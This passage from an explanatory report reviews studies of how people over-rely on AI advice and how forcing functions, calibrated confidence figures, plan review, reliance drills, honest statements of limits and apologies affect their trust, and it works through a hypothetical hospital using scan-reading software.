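*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three such designs on people who had to identify and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a pictured meal. In the first design, people answered before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third, they waited 30 seconds for it. Two simpler designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. The analysis covered 199 people.

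| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think made them more than three times as likely to succeed when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse than people without AI. Their performance across all questions didn't improve significantly. On the complete decision, which included choosing a replacement, they followed wrong advice 26 per cent of the time instead of 30, a difference that could be due to chance.

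Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and the designs mostly helped those who said they enjoyed hard thinking. Among them, the share following wrong advice about the ingredient fell from 77 to 57 per cent. Among the others it fell from 50 to 37 per cent, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. The people who benefited most also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the simpler ones.

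Forcing functions are harder to design for a language model, because a user can accept part of its text. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, asked 34 people to produce accurate answers to staff questions with help from a model that sometimes invented facts. The forcing functions, which included reading the source document first and drafting an answer before seeing the model's, improved the quality of the answers overall but didn't significantly reduce the damage from invented facts. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the model's text to the end, even where the two conflicted, which limits how much drafting first can help.

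The kind of question reviewers are asked matters too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained an error. Some people answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. People who examined assumptions missed errors less often than those who considered changes, but not significantly less often than those who got no questions. It is hard to draw a stronger conclusion from the study because people who examined assumptions gave the most accurate feedback in the raw results, but the least accurate after adjustment for differences between people and tasks.

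Careful work with AI also takes time. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) followed 20 professionals and found that working in ways that preserved their understanding tended to reduce how much of the task they completed. Experts more often broke the task down, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often copied and pasted. An employer who rewards only finished tasks will therefore discourage the habits that catch errors.

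### Showing uncertainty

One of the simpler designs in the meal experiment displayed the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain and let people decide when to think harder. As far as the researchers could tell, people who saw the confidence figure did no better than people who saw only an explanation.

A confidence figure can also mislead. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People answered alone, saw advice from a simulated AI with a confidence figure, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time in all three groups, but its average stated confidence was 60 per cent in one group, 70 per cent in another and 80 per cent in the third.

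The AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its confidence figures were right on average, but by only 7.2 points when it was overconfident and 6.5 when it was underconfident. An average error of ten points in the confidence figure therefore reduced the benefit of the advice by roughly two-fifths. Only about a quarter of the people who worked with a miscalibrated AI noticed whether it was overconfident or underconfident.

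### Reviewing an agent's plan

Users can also look for an AI agent's mistakes before the agent acts on them. In a study by He and colleagues, 248 people used an agent that planned an everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation. Some people could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could only watch.

Editing helped with one flawed plan. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, but the plan put both transactions into one step, and the agent could carry out only one action per step. Editing raised the task's success rate from zero to about 11 per cent.

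Editing also damaged good plans. In the simple task of setting and changing an alarm, where the plan was already correct, it lowered success from about 92 to 78 per cent. Approving individual actions helped more with a trip to Japan, raising success from about 5 to 22 per cent. The plan for that task was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Averaged over all six tasks, no arrangement was significantly better than the others, and people who reviewed both the plan and the actions reported a higher workload.

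Taking part also did not make people better judges of the plans. On the three tasks with flawed plans, they correctly judged whether to trust the plan in only 3 to 27 per cent of cases, whether or not they could edit it. The agent used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and newer agents probably write better plans. That would make routine review less useful, because there would be more plans that people could only make worse. Review would still make sense before an irreversible action, such as a payment.

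### Drills with faulty output

An organisation can't easily tell whether its staff still check an AI system's output when most of that output is correct. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) suggest putting deliberate mistakes into the output. They compare this to the fake scam emails that companies send to test whether employees would fall for a real one.

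In their example, medical students use a language model to help diagnose patients, and the model has a hidden instruction to give a convincing false answer. When asked which disorder goes with a certain heart sound, it names a narrowed valve instead of the correct answer, a hole between the upper chambers of the heart. Students who report the mistake pass, while those who accept it get a warning, and perhaps a course if it keeps happening.

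A single drill is weak evidence of how well one person catches errors. Someone who catches half of all errors will pass three drills in a row one time in eight. The drill also tests only whether students catch errors, so a student who rejected everything the model produced would pass every time. A fair drill would mix faulty answers with correct ones and count both the faulty answers a student accepts and the correct answers they reject.

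Hunter and colleagues warn that drills may make staff anxious, lead them to distrust good advice or cause them to switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. Investigators have to stop a faulty answer before it reaches a patient, and in settings such as the control of nuclear weapons they should never run a drill on the live system. The paper is a proposal, and a trial still needs to test whether the drills reduce over-reliance.

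### Do these measures make people rely too little?

The main objection to this is that people who learn to doubt bad advice may also reject good advice. Li and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 126 new participants. They told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, then gave them ten practice photographs with feedback on every answer and a summary of the AI's accuracy. Participants then worked through 30 more photographs without feedback.

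| People working with the overconfident AI | Without this support | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that it was overconfident | 26% | 74% |
| Misuse rate (relying on wrong advice) | 41.3% | 31.6% |
| Disuse rate (not relying on correct advice) | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| Trust in the accuracy of its answers | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Gain in accuracy from the advice | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

As intended, the support led people to follow less bad advice. But they also made less use of good advice, and the small improvement in their accuracy could easily be chance. A participant who fully understood the message would have subtracted ten points from the AI's confidence figures and kept the same opinion of its answers, since they were right as often as before. Many apparently concluded instead that an AI with inaccurate confidence figures must also be bad at recognising cities.

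With the well-calibrated AI, the same support caused no significant loss of trust and no significant increase in disuse. This suggests that people became more distrustful because of what they learned about the AI, not because they were asked to think about its reliability. But the researchers ran the two experiments separately, so they didn't randomly assign people to get the support or go without it. They also gave the explanation and the feedback together, so they can't tell which one caused the distrust.

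The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues shows signs of the same trade-off. A quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, and a rough calculation from the averages suggests that when the AI was right, people found the correct ingredient about 72 per cent of the time with immediate advice and 67 per cent with the forcing designs. This would explain why overall accuracy barely changed even though people did much better with the forcing designs when the AI was wrong.

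Whether such a measure is worthwhile depends heavily on how often the system is wrong. Suppose the imaginary hospital introduces a checklist that makes doctors reject 20 more of every 100 wrong readings, but also 4 more of every 100 correct ones. Assume that doctors get the scan right when they reject a wrong reading and get it wrong when they reject a correct one.

| | Wrong readings resisted | Correct readings rejected | Net change in correct results |
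|---|---|---|---|
| 800 adults | 8 more | 30 more | 22 fewer |
| 200 children | 12 more | 6 more | 6 more |

The hospital does better if doctors use the checklist for children and worse if they use it for everyone. For children, where the software errs 30 per cent of the time, the checklist breaks even if it stops 2.3 times as large a share of the wrong readings as of the correct ones. For adults, where it errs 5 per cent of the time, the ratio has to be 19. (If a missed pneumonia does more harm than a false alarm, the hospital should count the two kinds of error separately.)

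The objection therefore applies strongly to measures that make people equally doubtful of everything a system does, but much less to measures that make them doubtful mainly when the system is likely to be wrong.

### Stating limits honestly

A user will be less disappointed if she knows beforehand what the system can't do. Preparing people for mistakes helped in the email assistant experiment, although they didn't fully believe the accuracy gauge. The hospital's doctors also couldn't tell from an overall accuracy figure which patients to worry about. They would learn more from a notice on each child's scan saying that the manufacturer had tested the software only on adults.

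The manufacturer may not want to display that notice, because a company that admits a gap may lose the sale to one that doesn't mention it. Forcing functions create a similar problem. Buçinca and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, and the researchers expect such designs to be adopted less.

Li and colleagues warn that a company could also adjust confidence figures to influence what users do, which might harm users when the stakes are high. A user who sees "93 per cent" on the screen can't tell whether the company got that figure from a test or chose it because people accept more advice at 93 than at 80.

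Buyers can partly protect themselves by writing a success rate for each task into the contract and testing it on their own cases. A large hospital can do that, but someone using a chatbot at home can't. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) distinguishes trust in an assistant from trust in its developer, and argues that getting both right takes outside governance as well as good design and practice within organisations. Insurers might also help. Hunter and colleagues expect them to offer lower premiums to organisations that manage AI risks well, which would give buyers a financial reason to ask about limits that vendors would prefer not to mention.

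### Apologies, denials and promises

After a failure, designers can try to repair trust in the ways people do with each other. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023) describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes. After a mistake, the robot offered an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. By the third mistake, none of these fully restored people's belief that the robot was trustworthy.

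The researchers present the incomplete recovery of trust as a problem, because people may avoid the robot even after it has improved. But full recovery might have been worse, because a robot that promises to do better and then makes another mistake has given people a good reason to ignore its promises. Esterwood himself says that robots should master a new task before anyone tries to repair trust in them.

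Trust is harder to repair when people can't judge the system's work. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) asked 300 people whether they thought an AI had identified pictures correctly. Half saw shapes and half saw animals. Some pictures were familiar, such as circles or cats, while others showed obscure animals or invented shapes. Nobody told participants whether the AI was right, so they could recognise its errors only on the familiar pictures.

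The AI was accurate at first, then inaccurate, then accurate again. As it made more errors on familiar pictures, people also relied on it less for unfamiliar ones. This is reasonable if the AI is about equally good at both, but otherwise it can lead to unjustified trust or distrust. The hospital's doctors would be doing the same if they judged the software's reading of faint shadows by its accuracy on pneumonias they could see for themselves.

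Before the final phase, different groups saw an apology, a denial, a promise, a notice that the AI's model had been updated, or nothing. Better accuracy alone restored only part of the lost trust. The update notice worked best, followed by the apology and then the promise, which people doubted an AI could make at all. Denying the mistakes made people's distrust worse and was less effective than saying nothing.

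The AI was equally accurate in every group, so the messages caused the differences. After the update notice, people trusted the AI more than they had before it made any errors, although it had already been accurate then. Pareek and colleagues thus found that a manufacturer can raise trust with a one-sentence update notice, whether or not the update fixed anything.

### Deserving trust again

Suppose the software's manufacturer sends the hospital that sentence but changes nothing that affects children's scans. If the doctors go back to accepting every reading, they will again accept 60 misread children's scans a month. The message will have restored their over-reliance along with their trust. An honest apology would do the same damage if it also led them to accept every reading.

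For the software to deserve trust again, it has to improve or the hospital has to give it less to do. The hospital can act first by sending all children's scans to radiologists on the day it learns of the problem. The software itself hasn't changed, but it does its remaining work well, so the doctors have good reason to trust it with that work.

They may not do so if they have stopped opening the reports and no longer see when the software is right. The first stage of the earlier scheme can help, because the software reads scans in the background while doctors make every decision. At the end of the month, the hospital can show the doctors that the software was right for 760 of 800 adults. If it was wrong for 60 of 200 children, they should see that figure too and continue to distrust it for children.
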